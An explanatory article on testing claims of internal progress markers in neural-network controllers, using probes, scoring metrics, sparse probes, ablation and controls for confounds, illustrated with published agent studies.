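# Testing claims about internal signals in learned controllers with probes and ablation

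## Hidden state and what it means to claim a progress marker

A learned controller is a neural network that maps observations to actions one step at a time, with weights set by training or simulated evolution. Familiar examples are game-playing agents and robot policies. Researchers who examine these networks often report an internal signal that tracks progress, such as a number that is high while a teammate holds the flag or one that drops to zero after a meal. Such a signal, called a *progress marker*, records that an event has happened, how long ago or how often it happened, or how much of the task is left. An *event* is anything that happens at an identifiable step, such as a collision, a meal or a grasp.

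Some researchers look for progress markers to explain why an agent plays well. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents on a capture-the-flag video game (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018) and found a neuron that was active when, and only when, a teammate carried the flag. They took findings like this as signs that skilled play depends on a rich internal representation of the game. Others want a signal they can monitor while a robot runs. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, 2026) looked for a progress signal inside a vision-language-action model. This is a robot policy, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that turns images and an instruction into actions. If the internal estimate of progress stalls, the robot may be in a situation outside its training.

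Alignment researchers ask whether a trained network pursues objectives of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. This definition concerns the algorithm a network runs, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether the network is an optimizer, and somebody has to examine its internals. Finding a progress marker there would show little about whether the network is an optimizer, because a network that searches through plans might well need one, but so might a network that only switches between two fixed routines.

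### Observation, hidden state, action

At each step t the controller receives an observation o_t, which might be a camera image, a set of joint angles or the contents of a few grid squares. From it the controller computes a list of internal activations, the *hidden state* h_t, and from the hidden state it computes an action. One number in that list is a *unit*, or neuron. In a recurrent controller the new hidden state depends on the old one as well as on the observation:

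h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t)

The weights fix the function f, which stays the same from step to step. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023) describe the simplest version in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*. It joins the observation and the previous state into one list, multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and passes each result through a squashing function such as tanh. Some designs also feed in the previous action, so the hidden state can record the controller's actions as well as its observations. Many of the agents below use a more elaborate recurrent layer, the long short-term memory (LSTM), designed to hold information over longer stretches.

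A controller needs a hidden state of this kind because observations usually leave something out. Schlegel and colleagues require that a good state h_t satisfy E[G_t | h_t] = E[G_t | h_t, the whole history], where G_t is the discounted sum of future rewards. Once you know the state, the rest of the history doesn't change the expected future reward. This gives some reason to expect progress markers. If a recent meal changes expected future reward but leaves no trace in the current observation, an adequate state has to differ between an agent that has just eaten and one that has not. The condition doesn't specify what form the difference takes, so it could be in one unit or spread across a hundred.

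Without recurrence, the update is h_t = f(o_t), so identical observations produce identical hidden states regardless of what came before. A feedforward controller like this has no internal memory, but it can still behave as if it had one. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) gave agents a task in which a red cue flashes, a yellow cue flashes after a delay of 10 to 100 frames, and the agent must wait for the same delay again before looking at a target. The recurrent agent learned this almost perfectly. The feedforward agent also learned it, though more slowly and less precisely, by moving its gaze along a stereotyped path after the red cue and leaving that path when the yellow cue appeared, so that its gaze position tracked elapsed time. Its hidden unit activity also varied with the length of the interval, although none of it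 persisted from one step to the next. Decoding elapsed time from a hidden state therefore does not by itself show that the state carries that information forward from earlier steps.

Behaviour can be just as ambiguous. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares recurrent and non-recurrent agents that judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. Both solved the task with similar sensitivity in their choices and response times, and the non-recurrent agents learned it faster. Decision information built up gradually before the response in a representative unit from a recurrent agent, but appeared only on the last step in a unit from a non-recurrent agent, as if that agent had been waiting for a single sample strong enough to act on.

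### A latch in six steps

The simplest marker with a memory is a *latch*, a unit that switches on at an event and stays on until it gets a reset. Let e_t be 1 at a step where the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let r_t mark resets in the same way. Then define

h_t = 1 if 2h_(t-1) + 3e_t − 4r_t − 1 is above 0, and h_t = 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the unit starts at 0, the event comes at step 2 and the reset at step 5.

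| Step | h_(t-1) | e_t | r_t | Sum | h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Steps 3 and 6 have the same inputs, no event and no reset, and yet the unit is on at step 3 and off at step 6. All of that difference comes from the term 2h_(t-1), the connection from the unit to itself. The connection has to be strong enough: with a weight of 0.5 in place of 2, the sum at step 3 would be −0.5 and the unit would drop out one step after the event. (If event and reset coincide, the sum is −2 or 0, neither of which is above 0, so the reset wins.)

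A real controller has no input labelled e_t, so its earlier computations have to extract a proxy for the event from the pixels or sensors. The latch will follow that proxy rather than the event itself.

*Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999) describes a similar unit in small recurrent networks evolved to steer foragers around a walled grid, with poison scattered everywhere and food in one corner only. Some of the foragers had no position sensor. In successful agents of this kind, one neuron fires by default, and its connection to itself is strong enough to keep it firing, as 2h_(t-1) does above. Eating switches the neuron off, whereas the event a latch records would normally switch it on. The self-connection does not keep the neuron silent, so noisy input from the other neurons eventually pushes it back over its threshold,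 after 4.74 steps on average. While the neuron is silent, the forager grazes, turning aside to inspect whatever lies next to it. While the neuron fires, the forager explores in straight lines.

### Other kinds of marker

Setting the self-connection in the worked example to zero turns the unit into a *momentary event detector*, which is on at step 2, when the event occurs, and off at every other step. It matches the latch exactly at step 2 and differs from it only at later steps.

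A *timer* records how long ago the event happened. Its activity can ramp or oscillate, so someone who looks only for a steadily rising unit could easily miss it. Deverett and colleagues found a ramp in their recurrent agent. The main pattern of activity across its 128 LSTM cell-state units rose from the red cue until the yellow cue, then fell back to its starting value over the same length of time. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent performing an interval timing task*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to mark every fourth frame of a video and found oscillations in its LSTM units with a period of four steps. The units with the largest weights towards the "mark now" action oscillated most strongly. In a variant where a red frame signals the start of timing, strong oscillations near the target frequency appeared only after that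 frame.

The forager's neuron is a timer only in a looser sense. Its average activity rises with the number of steps since the last meal, and Aharonov-Barki and colleagues describe it as remembering that number. But the smooth curve is an average over many lives. On any single step, the neuron is either firing or silent, which gives the agent one bit.

A *counter* records how often an event has happened. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin evolved agents for a counting task that depends on memory. Some of the agents had simple on-off neurons. A single on-off unit can only distinguish "none" from "at least one". To tell apart zero, one, two and three events, a network needs at least two such units or one unit with graded values. A network of on-off neurons therefore has to spread any higher count across several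 units.

The last kind is a *graded estimate of how much of the task remains*. Bhardwaj and colleagues define it as τ = 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the run. At step 30 of a 120-step run, τ is 0.75, and it falls to 0 at the end. The label measures time rather than achievement, so a robot that spends the first half of a run lining up its gripper counts as half finished, whether or not it has picked anything up.

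### Four claims in one

The statement "the controller holds a progress marker" contains at least four claims, and good evidence for one may give very little support to the next.

Information about an event is *present* in the state if someone who sees only h_t can tell whether the event has happened. Researchers usually test for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from a frozen hidden state. Jaderberg and colleagues applied this notion to 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?". They said that the agent knew a fact when logistic regression on its internal state modelled the fact accurately. On whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases, the regression scored 91% for their agent and 70% for a simpler one, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

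The claim that a progress marker is present in the hidden state fails if probes do no better than guessing on fresh runs, although a simple probe may miss a more complicated encoding. Probes can succeed fairly easily. When Deverett and colleagues froze an LSTM at its random starting weights and trained only the rest of the agent, it learned the timing task as well as the ordinary version. This suggests that random recurrent connections already carry usable traces of elapsed time, unless that agent tracked time by moving its gaze instead. If they do carry such traces, finding them in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced them.

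Saying that the marker is *localised* in one unit is a stronger claim. It can mean either that the unit alone is enough to read the event or that no other unit carries it. The first, weaker reading is false if the unit predicts the event much worse than the whole state does, and the second is false if the probe still works without that unit in its input. Localisation can also change during training. In the capture-the-flag agents, knowledge that was distributed over many units after 45,000 games was in a single highly discriminative neuron at around 200,000. Networks may also store more signals than they have units by representing the signals with overlapping combinations of units, which is known as superposition. In that case, a signal can't be clearly assigned to one unit.

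To find out whether the controller *uses* the marker, researchers have to interfere with it, because this is a causal question that reading the signal can't settle. *Ablation* removes what a unit or a combination of units carries, for example by holding it at zero or at its average. *Clamping* holds a unit at a chosen value while the controller runs. *Overwriting* replaces a signal's value with the one it would have in another situation. The clamping result from Aharonov-Barki and colleagues is about as direct as this sort of evidence gets. When they clamped the forager's neuron on, the agent explored wherever it stood, and when they clamped it off, the agent grazed.

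The claim that a controller uses a marker is weakened if behaviour stays the same under such interference, provided that no other unit has compensated for the loss. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports an experiment that held the entire recurrent state of agents controlling simulated robot arms at its average values. Performance fell significantly for agents trained under randomly varied conditions but only slightly for the others, so the others would have made little use of a marker in their recurrent state, however easy it was to read.

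A marker is *rightly named* if it tracks the event it is named for and not something that merely tends to accompany that event. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Training gives no way to tell "reach the door" from "reach something red", and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects will show which one the agent learned. The same problem arose with the foragers. A map of the neuron's average activity shows it quiet inside the food zone and active outside, which fits either a place detector or a response to eating. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested this by moving the food. In foragers with a position sensor, the map stayed where it was and performance fell almost to zero, so "place detector" was the right name. In foragers without the sensor, the quiet patch moved with the food because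 the neuron was responding to meals.

Even the name "time since the last meal" fits the neuron less well outside the conditions in which the agents evolved. The neuron's return to firing depends on noise from the surroundings, including the poison, and in arenas with less poison than the agents had evolved with, its average activity stopped rising steadily after a meal. In general, a test refutes a name if it separates the named event from something that usually occurs with it and the unit's activity follows the latter.

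Harding (2023) proposes a similar list in the philosophy paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*: a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern could at least in principle misrepresent the property. The first two conditions match presence and use above. Location has no counterpart, since Harding attributes the representation to the pattern of activations and does not require a single unit to carry it. The third condition is related to naming, because whether a signal is in error depends on what it is said to mark. Suppose that a latch comes on when a robot's gripper closes on empty air. The latch is in error if it is taken to mark "object grasped", and that error might explain why the robot then moves its empty gripper to the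 bin, but it is correct if it is taken to mark "gripper closed".

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation can omit the condition. On either view, someone with a candidate grasp marker would collect the runs in which the gripper closed on nothing and check the unit's activation in them.

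## Finding a unit that follows an event

Researchers need a candidate unit before they can check a grasp marker on runs in which the gripper closed on nothing. They usually find one by searching the whole hidden state. They record hidden states and the true times of the event over many *episodes* (complete runs, such as a game or an attempt at a task), average each unit's activity around the event, and score every unit. They then confirm the best one on episodes they did not use to choose it.

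### Averaging around the event

The true times of the event have to come from outside the network. A simulator can provide them directly, and Jaderberg and colleagues read theirs from the game engine at every point of a match. On a real robot, they may have to come from a force sensor or a person watching the video. For each step t, the log then holds the activations h_t and a label y_t, which is 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 if not.

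If the event happens N times, at steps t_1 to t_N, the *event-aligned average* of unit i at lag k is

A_i(k) = [h_i(t_1 + k) + … + h_i(t_N + k)] / N

Negative lags are steps before the event and positive lags are steps after it. In a plot of a unit's average from k = −20 to k = 20, a momentary detector shows a spike at 0, a latch shows a rise that lasts, and a timer shows a ramp or an oscillation that starts at the event. If a unit's average begins to climb ten steps before a collision, the unit is doing more than recording the collision and may be following the approach to the wall.

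The plot needs a comparison, because a unit that is always high will also look high around the event. The usual comparison is the same average around steps without the event, taken from similar points in the episode. If grasps tend to come late in an episode, any unit that drifts upwards with time will be higher around grasps than around steps picked at random.

Averages can also hide what a unit does in a single episode. Suppose a latch switches on at every event and switches off after a delay that varies evenly between 1 and 20 steps. Each time, the unit drops from 1 to 0 in one step, but its average falls in a straight line over 20 steps, as a timer's might. Plotting a few dozen single episodes under the average will show the difference.

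Jaderberg and colleagues used a coarser version of this idea. Their 200 yes-or-no facts came from asking 40 questions about the game at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. For each fact, they also subtracted the average hidden state when the fact was false from the average when it was true, which gives one number per unit.

### Scoring a unit

The quickest score is a difference of averages like this one, divided by the unit's standard deviation so that units on different scales can be compared. It doesn't show how much the unit's activations on event steps overlap with those on other steps.

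The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, measures the overlap. At a given threshold, the unit counts as "on" whenever its activation is above the threshold. The true positive rate is the share of event steps on which the unit is on, and the false positive rate is the share of other steps on which it is on. Plotting the first rate against the second at every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen event step has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other step, with ties counting as half. If a unit's activations are 0.9 and 0.6 on two event steps and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three others, the event step has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

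An irrelevant unit has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. A unit that switches off at the event, as the forager's neuron did after a meal, scores close to 0, so a search should keep the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. The 91% and 70% that Jaderberg and colleagues reported for "both flags are stray" are AUCs of probes that read the whole state. Given one moment when both flags were stray and one when they were not, the probe on their agent gave the first moment the higher score 91% of the time.

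Two other scores depend on a particular threshold. *Precision* is the share of the unit's "on" steps that are event steps, and *recall* is the share of event steps on which the unit is on. Writing TP for event steps with the unit on, FP for other steps with the unit on, and FN for event steps with the unit off:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision and recall together can suggest what is wrong with a unit's label. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched language models for neurons that follow particular properties of text. In a search for passive verbs, they found a neuron that was on for every passive verb, but also for neighbouring prepositions and some participles. This high recall with low precision suggests that the unit responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. In a search for verbs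 in general, they found a neuron that was on for most verbs but not for passive ones. Its high precision and low recall suggest that it responds to something narrower than the label. In a robot, a supposed grasp unit with perfect recall and poor precision might follow every closing of the gripper.

The label also has to suit the kind of marker. The latch in the six-step example was on at steps 2, 3 and 4. It has a precision of one in three when scored against "the event is happening now", but it is perfect when scored against "the event has happened since the last reset". A search that uses only the first label could easily rank a perfect latch below a mediocre detector.

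### When the event is rare

Most events worth marking fill few steps, and this makes some scores misleading. Suppose that an event fills 2% of steps and that a unit is on for 95% of event steps and 3% of the rest. Over 10,000 steps, the counts are:

| | Unit on | Unit off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No event | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

Recall is 95%, but precision is 190/484, or about 39%, so when the unit is on, the event is more likely to be absent than present. Accuracy, the share of all steps on which the unit and the label agree, is (190 + 9,506)/10,000, or 97.0%. This is lower than the 98% accuracy of a rule that always answers "no".

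The AUC of this on-off unit is 0.96 however common the event is, because AUC depends only on how often the unit is on during event steps and how often it is on during other steps. Precision also depends on how common the event is. It would be 97% if the event filled half of all steps, but 0.3% if it filled one step in ten thousand. A researcher who balances the data by drawing equal numbers of event steps and other steps will therefore get a precision that ordinary runs would not reproduce. Balancing is reasonable for fitting a probe. Jaderberg and colleagues did it, but they reported AUC, which balancing does not distort. Researchers should measure accuracy and precision on steps in their natural proportions, and report them next to the score of a rule that always gives the more common answer.

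The unit in the example is still informative, because the chance of an event is 1 in 50 on an average step and about 2 in 5 when the unit is on. The timing of the 294 false positives can help show what the unit follows. If most of them fall just after an event, the unit is probably a short-lived latch that the researcher has scored against the wrong label. If they fall when the robot passes close to an obstacle without touching it, the unit probably follows proximity.

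### Picking the best of thousands

A search through thousands of units will find one that seems to follow the event even if all of them are unrelated to it. For example, if a recording has 1,000 steps, 20 of them event steps, and the controller has 3,072 unrelated units, each unit's AUC will differ from 0.5 by chance. With m event steps and n other steps, all independent, the standard deviation of the AUC is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), which is about 0.065 here. The largest of 3,072 such scores is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above 0.5, so the search would select a unit with an AUC of about 0.73. On fresh episodes, that unit's AUC would drop back to around 0.5. The score that made a unit the best of many is too high on average, an effect called *selection bias*.

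Real recordings are worse than the formula suggests, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Twenty event steps from two long collisions provide little more evidence than two observations. For the same reason, the researcher should hold out whole episodes for the test. If the researcher assigns steps at random, step 41 may go into the search and step 42 into the test, with almost the same hidden state in both. Jaderberg and colleagues split their 4.5 million game situations by episode and used three-fold cross-validation, fitting the probe on two thirds of the episodes, testing it on the remaining third, and repeating this so that each third served once as the test set.

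Every choice that depends on the data, including the unit, the threshold, the lag and the wording of the label, has to be made on the search side of the split. Picking the unit on the full recording and then cross-validating only the threshold leaves the selection bias in place. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this rule in its work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a language model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. When tuning a classifier on a handful of those features, the study repeats the choice of features inside every training fold and measures the final accuracy on separate test examples.

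Another safeguard is to pair each episode's hidden states with the event times of a different episode and run the entire search again. The best unit's score on these mismatched data reflects only luck or patterns that all episodes share, such as events tending to come late. The candidate unit from the correctly paired data has to score higher than this.

### Probes that shrink to a few units

Scoring units one by one misses pairs that predict the event only in combination. A logistic probe reads all d units at once and turns them into a probability that the event is happening:

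p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w_1h_1 + … + w_dh_d)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average prediction error L. With thousands of units, almost every weight is nonzero, so it is hard to tell from the probe where the information is. An *L1 penalty* makes more of the weights zero by adding λ(|w_1| + … + |w_d|) to L, which penalises each weight in proportion to its size.

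Many weights then end up at exactly zero. Moving a weight away from zero by a small amount δ adds λδ to the penalty and reduces the error by about g_iδ, where g_i is the steepness of L with respect to that weight. The weight stays at zero as long as g_i is no larger than λ. In a logistic probe, g_i is the size of the average of (y_t − p_t)h_i over all steps, so it measures how closely the unit follows the errors that the rest of the probe still makes. A penalty on the squares of the weights leaves most weights small but not zero, because that penalty is negligible close to zero.

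Suppose λ is 0.05 and, with all weights at zero, g is 0.12 for unit A and 0.09 for unit B. Both values exceed λ, so either unit could enter the probe. But if B is nearly a copy of A, the errors that remain once A has its weight have little to do with B. B's g might then fall to 0.02, below λ, and B stays out. The surviving units are therefore enough to make the prediction, but they are not a full list of the units that carry the event. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this for sparse probes in general, and suggest removing the units already found and searching again.

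Researchers first rescale all units to the same spread, since a unit with small activations would otherwise need a large weight and incur a larger penalty. They then raise λ until accuracy begins to fall. The penalty also shrinks the weights that survive, so it helps to then fit an ordinary logistic probe on only the chosen units, as Gurnee and colleagues did. A probe that reads at most k units is called *k-sparse*, and with k = 1 it is a threshold on a single unit.

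### The collision units

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues used an L1 penalty to find units that register collisions in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023). Their agents move through virtual copies of real houses towards a goal given as coordinates, with no camera or collision sensor. At each time step the network receives the goal, the agent's position and heading relative to the start, a signal that the goal is close, and the previous action. The possible actions are a 25-centimetre step forward, a 10-degree turn to either side, and a stop. Even so, the agents reached the goal in about 95% of episodes in houses they had never visited, mostly by following walls.

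An agent like this can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual. The input contains only the current position, so the network has to compare it with something in its memory. To test whether the network detects collisions, Wijmans and colleagues trained a logistic probe to tell from the hidden state whether the last action had caused one. They fitted the probe on a million steps and tested it on 20,000 steps from separate validation data, where it was right 98% of the time.

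The full state has 3,072 numbers because each of the three LSTM layers has 512 hidden values and 512 cell values. Wijmans and colleagues retrained the probe with penalties from 0 to 1,000. For each penalty, they ranked the units by the size of their weights and counted how many they had to keep to get 99% of the full probe's performance. They chose a penalty that gave a short list of units without much loss of accuracy. Ten units were enough for 96%.

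With a million training steps, luck in choosing ten of the 3,072 units can't explain much of that result. The base rate is a bigger worry, because Wijmans and colleagues compare their 98% with 50% for random guessing but don't report what share of steps were collisions. If 10% were, always answering "no collision" would score 90%, and the ten-unit probe would make a bit less than half as many errors.

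The ten units also encode more than collisions. When Wijmans and colleagues plotted the units' joint activity in two dimensions, the points formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward moves without a collision, and two for turns. The network receives its previous action as an input, and if that action was a turn, this input alone rules out a collision. A stricter score would use only steps that follow a forward move, where detecting a collision depends on how far the agent moved.

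Wijmans and colleagues call these "collision-detection neurons", but they don't give a score for each of the ten individually. The label also covers only the most recent action. The result is good evidence that some or all of the ten units detect a collision when it happens, but it doesn't show whether the network keeps a record of the collision afterward.

### When one unit really carries the signal

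The largest body of evidence on sparse probes comes from language models. Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of context, such as French text, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. They checked these neurons by recording their activation on every word fragment. The fit was close but not perfect, since the French neuron also activated on French names in English text.

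Their search for neurons that detect compound words had a different result. They looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to either word in other phrases, and did the same for 20 other compounds. For each compound, they found many neurons with almost perfect scores. On a much wider body of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The probe had compared "social security" only with phrases that shared one of its words, so a neuron could score well and still respond to thousands of other things.

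Even a random sample of comparison steps can mislead. One neuron had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers. But when Gurnee and colleagues counted every time it was active, titles made up less than half. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in ordinary text that they hardly affected the score.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found the same gap in newer models. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate one layer of a model using a few active features at a time. On a standard set of sparse-probing tasks, neurons did as well as or better than the features of all eight transcoders tested. They then selected the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases and got a mean AUC of 0.988. But the text on which each chosen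 neuron was most active was almost never the phrase it was chosen for. For transcoder features, it was the right phrase in 75.6% of cases.

An AUC of 0.988 means that, on average, 1.2% of other positions have a higher activation than an occurrence of the phrase. If the phrase turns up 100 times in a million words, about 12,000 other positions outrank a typical occurrence. The same problem arises with a controller event that happens once or twice in a long episode. The remedy is to run fresh episodes, collect every step on which the candidate unit is on, and sort those steps by what was happening. Checking only the highest activations is not enough, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are much cleaner there than over their full range.

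If the best single unit predicts a label poorly and the best three predict it well, the network may have spread one signal over shared units, or the label may combine several simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with separate neurons for living, female and soccer. The collision label is also a combination, of "tried to move forward" and "moved less than expected". Needing ten units to predict it therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks single units that each represent one feature.

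These results suggest that single units encode properties that are common and important to the task, while the many rarer properties share units. Flag possession would then be a good candidate for a single-unit code in a capture-the-flag agent. But the evidence comes from language models, and a recurrent controller with a few hundred units may encode properties differently.

### The flag unit

Jaderberg and colleagues used a very simple search to find the neuron they describe as active if and only if a teammate holds the flag. They recorded 100 games of 4,500 steps each against scripted opponents. For each game situation, they fitted a decision tree with a single split, which finds the one unit and threshold that best separate the steps where the situation holds from the rest. If the split was more than 97% accurate over the 450,000 steps, they called the unit distinctly selective. Their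 main agent had four such units, and a comparison agent trained only against itself with hand-set rewards had two. DeepMind's *Capture the Flag*, a 2019 post about the same agents, mentions another of these neurons, which is active when the opponents have taken the agent's own flag.

The test does not fully support "if and only if", because a unit could pass with up to 13,500 wrong steps. A rule that never predicts a situation would also pass the 97% threshold if that situation fills less than 3% of steps, and the supplement includes neither the base rates nor a held-out set for this test. This is probably a small problem for the flag unit, since a pair of these agents captured at least 16 flags on average in a five-minute game against two humans, so a teammate must often be carrying one. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the unit's activations separately for each flag situation, a comparison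 that does not depend on how common the situations are.

The flag signal became concentrated in one neuron only later in training, so a 1-sparse probe on an early version of the network would have missed a signal that a full probe could detect. Researchers should therefore report which version of a network they searched.

Players' screens show the status of the flags, so the unit may follow the flag by reading the display at every step rather than by remembering what happened. Jaderberg and colleagues looked at which pixels most affected a related neuron, which tracks whether an opponent holds a flag. In the one scene they show, these pixels were first on the opponent with the flag, then on both opponents, and finally, after the flag had returned to its base, in the on-screen information.

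The flag unit is also separate from what the paper calls the agent's *internal reward*. Winning or losing a match gives too little feedback for learning, so each agent has a table of weights for 13 game events, such as picking up the flag or seeing a teammate capture it. The table turns game points into the reward that training maximises. The weights start at random, and copying and mutation across a population of 30 agents adjust them towards whatever wins matches. The internal reward is a training signal and the agent does not consult it as it plays, although DeepMind's post can give that impression by saying that it lets agents "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". The table lies outside the network, so a large weight on an event does not imply that any unit tracks that event.

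The agent's recurrent network receives the previous step's reward as an input, and a teammate picking up the flag is one of the 13 events, so a pulse of reward could help switch the flag unit on. Running the trained agent with the reward input held at zero would show whether the unit still follows the flag.

Nobody in either project tested whether the agents use these units, and a highly selective unit may matter little to behaviour. The 2018 capture-the-flag paper has a supplementary section called "Ablation", but it compares agents trained without certain components, such as the evolved rewards. It reports no experiment that silences a unit in a trained agent. Wijmans and colleagues do not ablate the ten collision units in their main text or appendices. They did restrict the agent's whole memory by rebuilding the hidden state from only the last k observations. With k = 1 the agents almost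 never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until k was about 1,000. The agents clearly need their memory, but this experiment does not show whether the collision units contribute to it.

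## Other explanations of a good probe score

If a probe predicts an event accurately on new episodes, the hidden state must differ between steps with the event and steps without it. That difference may come from the current input, an upcoming action or the time elapsed in the episode, rather than from a record of the event. A flexible probe may also have memorised the answers. Researchers can check most of these possibilities on recorded episodes before changing anything inside the network.

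### The observation already shows the event

The controller computes h_t partly from o_t, so anything visible in the observation can also appear in the hidden state. The control is a second probe that predicts the event from o_t alone. If it scores as well as the first probe on the same test episodes, the first probe's score is not evidence of memory.

The comparison is fair only if the second probe is good enough. A logistic probe on raw pixels may miss a flag icon that moves around the screen. The hidden state would then seem to add information when it only makes the same information easier to extract. With images, the second probe should be a small vision network trained for the purpose. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language research, lists such dedicated models among the upper bounds researchers use to put a probe's score in context.

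A probe on the last k observations extends the test to recent history. The controller computes h_t from its observations so far, so a good enough probe on the whole history would match a probe on h_t. The test therefore measures how large k must be before the two probes score about the same. If the hidden-state probe scores 0.95, and the history probe scores 0.70 with 10 observations and 0.94 with 50, the hidden state probably carries information from more than 10 steps back. For the collision units in the blind navigation agents, a probe on the last two observations should do nearly as well as one on the hidden state.

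Another option is to make the observation uninformative. Pednekar and colleagues did this in 2025 with the agent that marks every fourth frame of a video. They played it a blank video, whose frames are all identical, and the agent kept marking the interval while its LSTM units kept oscillating. Both of its actions only advance the video, so it could not have used its behaviour to change its input, and the time signal must have come from the recurrent connections.

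### The unit follows the action

A robot that has just grasped an object usually lifts it. Suppose the controller lifts on 90% of steps after a grasp and on 10% of other steps, and a unit is on exactly when the controller lifts. This unit has an AUC of 0.90 as a marker for "object grasped". Controlling for the action means comparing only steps with the same action. The unit is always on during lifting steps and always off during the others, so its AUC within each group is 0.5.

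If the controller assigns probabilities to its actions, matching steps on those probabilities is better than matching them on the action taken. The controller might lift on two steps but give lifting a probability of 0.51 on one and 0.99 on the other, and the activation of a unit that tracks this probability would still differ between them.

Matching fails when the same action always follows the event, because there are no steps left to compare. A researcher can then override the controller, for example by holding the arm still for a few steps after the grasp while the hidden state continues to update. This stops the movement but not the controller's tendency to choose it, so a unit that stays on might still encode the lift action.

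The frame-marking agent has this problem because the units with the most influence on its "mark" action peak on the step when it marks, so they could be tracking either elapsed time or the action. The frequency analysis can't separate the two, because a unit that pulses at every mark also has a period of four steps. The three steps between marks are a better test because the action is the same on all three and only the elapsed time differs. A unit that tracks time should change across those steps, while a unit that encodes only the chosen action should stay flat.

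### The unit follows time or place

Events often happen at a typical point in an episode. Suppose that episodes last 100 steps and the event happens once, at a random moment between steps 40 and 60. If the label is "the event has happened", a unit that just counts steps has an AUC of about 0.99, although it has no connection with the event.

The control is to compare different episodes at the same step. At step 50, the event has happened in about half of the episodes and not in the others. The step counter has the same value in all of them, so its AUC is 0.5, whereas a latch still separates them perfectly. A simulator makes stronger versions possible, with the event at step 10, at step 90 or not at all. If the unit still rises around step 50 in episodes without the event, it is probably following time. (A baseline that knows only the time matters even more for probes of task progress in robots,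 where the label itself is usually a fraction of elapsed time.)

Place needs the same treatment. The researchers who evolved the foragers moved the food to separate a place detector from a response to eating. A place signal can also be mistaken for a time signal. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents on a memory task in which a stimulus appeared on the left or right. After a delay, the agent had to choose the other side. In one version, the agents could move around a triangular arena during the delay. Many of the agents' units peaked or ramped at consistent times, as a timer would.

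Lin and colleagues then measured how much information the units' activity carried about stimulus, time and location together, and how much was lost when they shuffled each one. Only shuffling location caused a significant loss. In the version where the agents could not move, shuffling time had also caused a significant loss. Some units that seemed to track time in the arena may therefore have been tracking the agent's route. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the units carried no separate information about time, but the regular peaks and ramps in their activity can't be taken as evidence that they did.

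### Timing by movement

An agent can also use its route to keep time, as the feedforward agents did when they timed an interval by moving their gaze. Deverett and colleagues call this *autostigmergy*, meaning that the agent's own movements leave information in its surroundings, which it reads back later.

The evidence for this explanation is good. Agents without a memory needed something visible to change during the wait, and nothing in the task description suggests that anything changed except the direction of their gaze. On average, their gaze moved further along its path for longer intervals, whereas the recurrent agents kept their gaze near the starting point while they measured the interval. The hidden units that varied with the interval were therefore responding to changes on the screen that tracked elapsed time. Pushing the gaze back along its path between the two cues would test this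 directly, and should make the agent respond too early. Deverett and colleagues report no such test.

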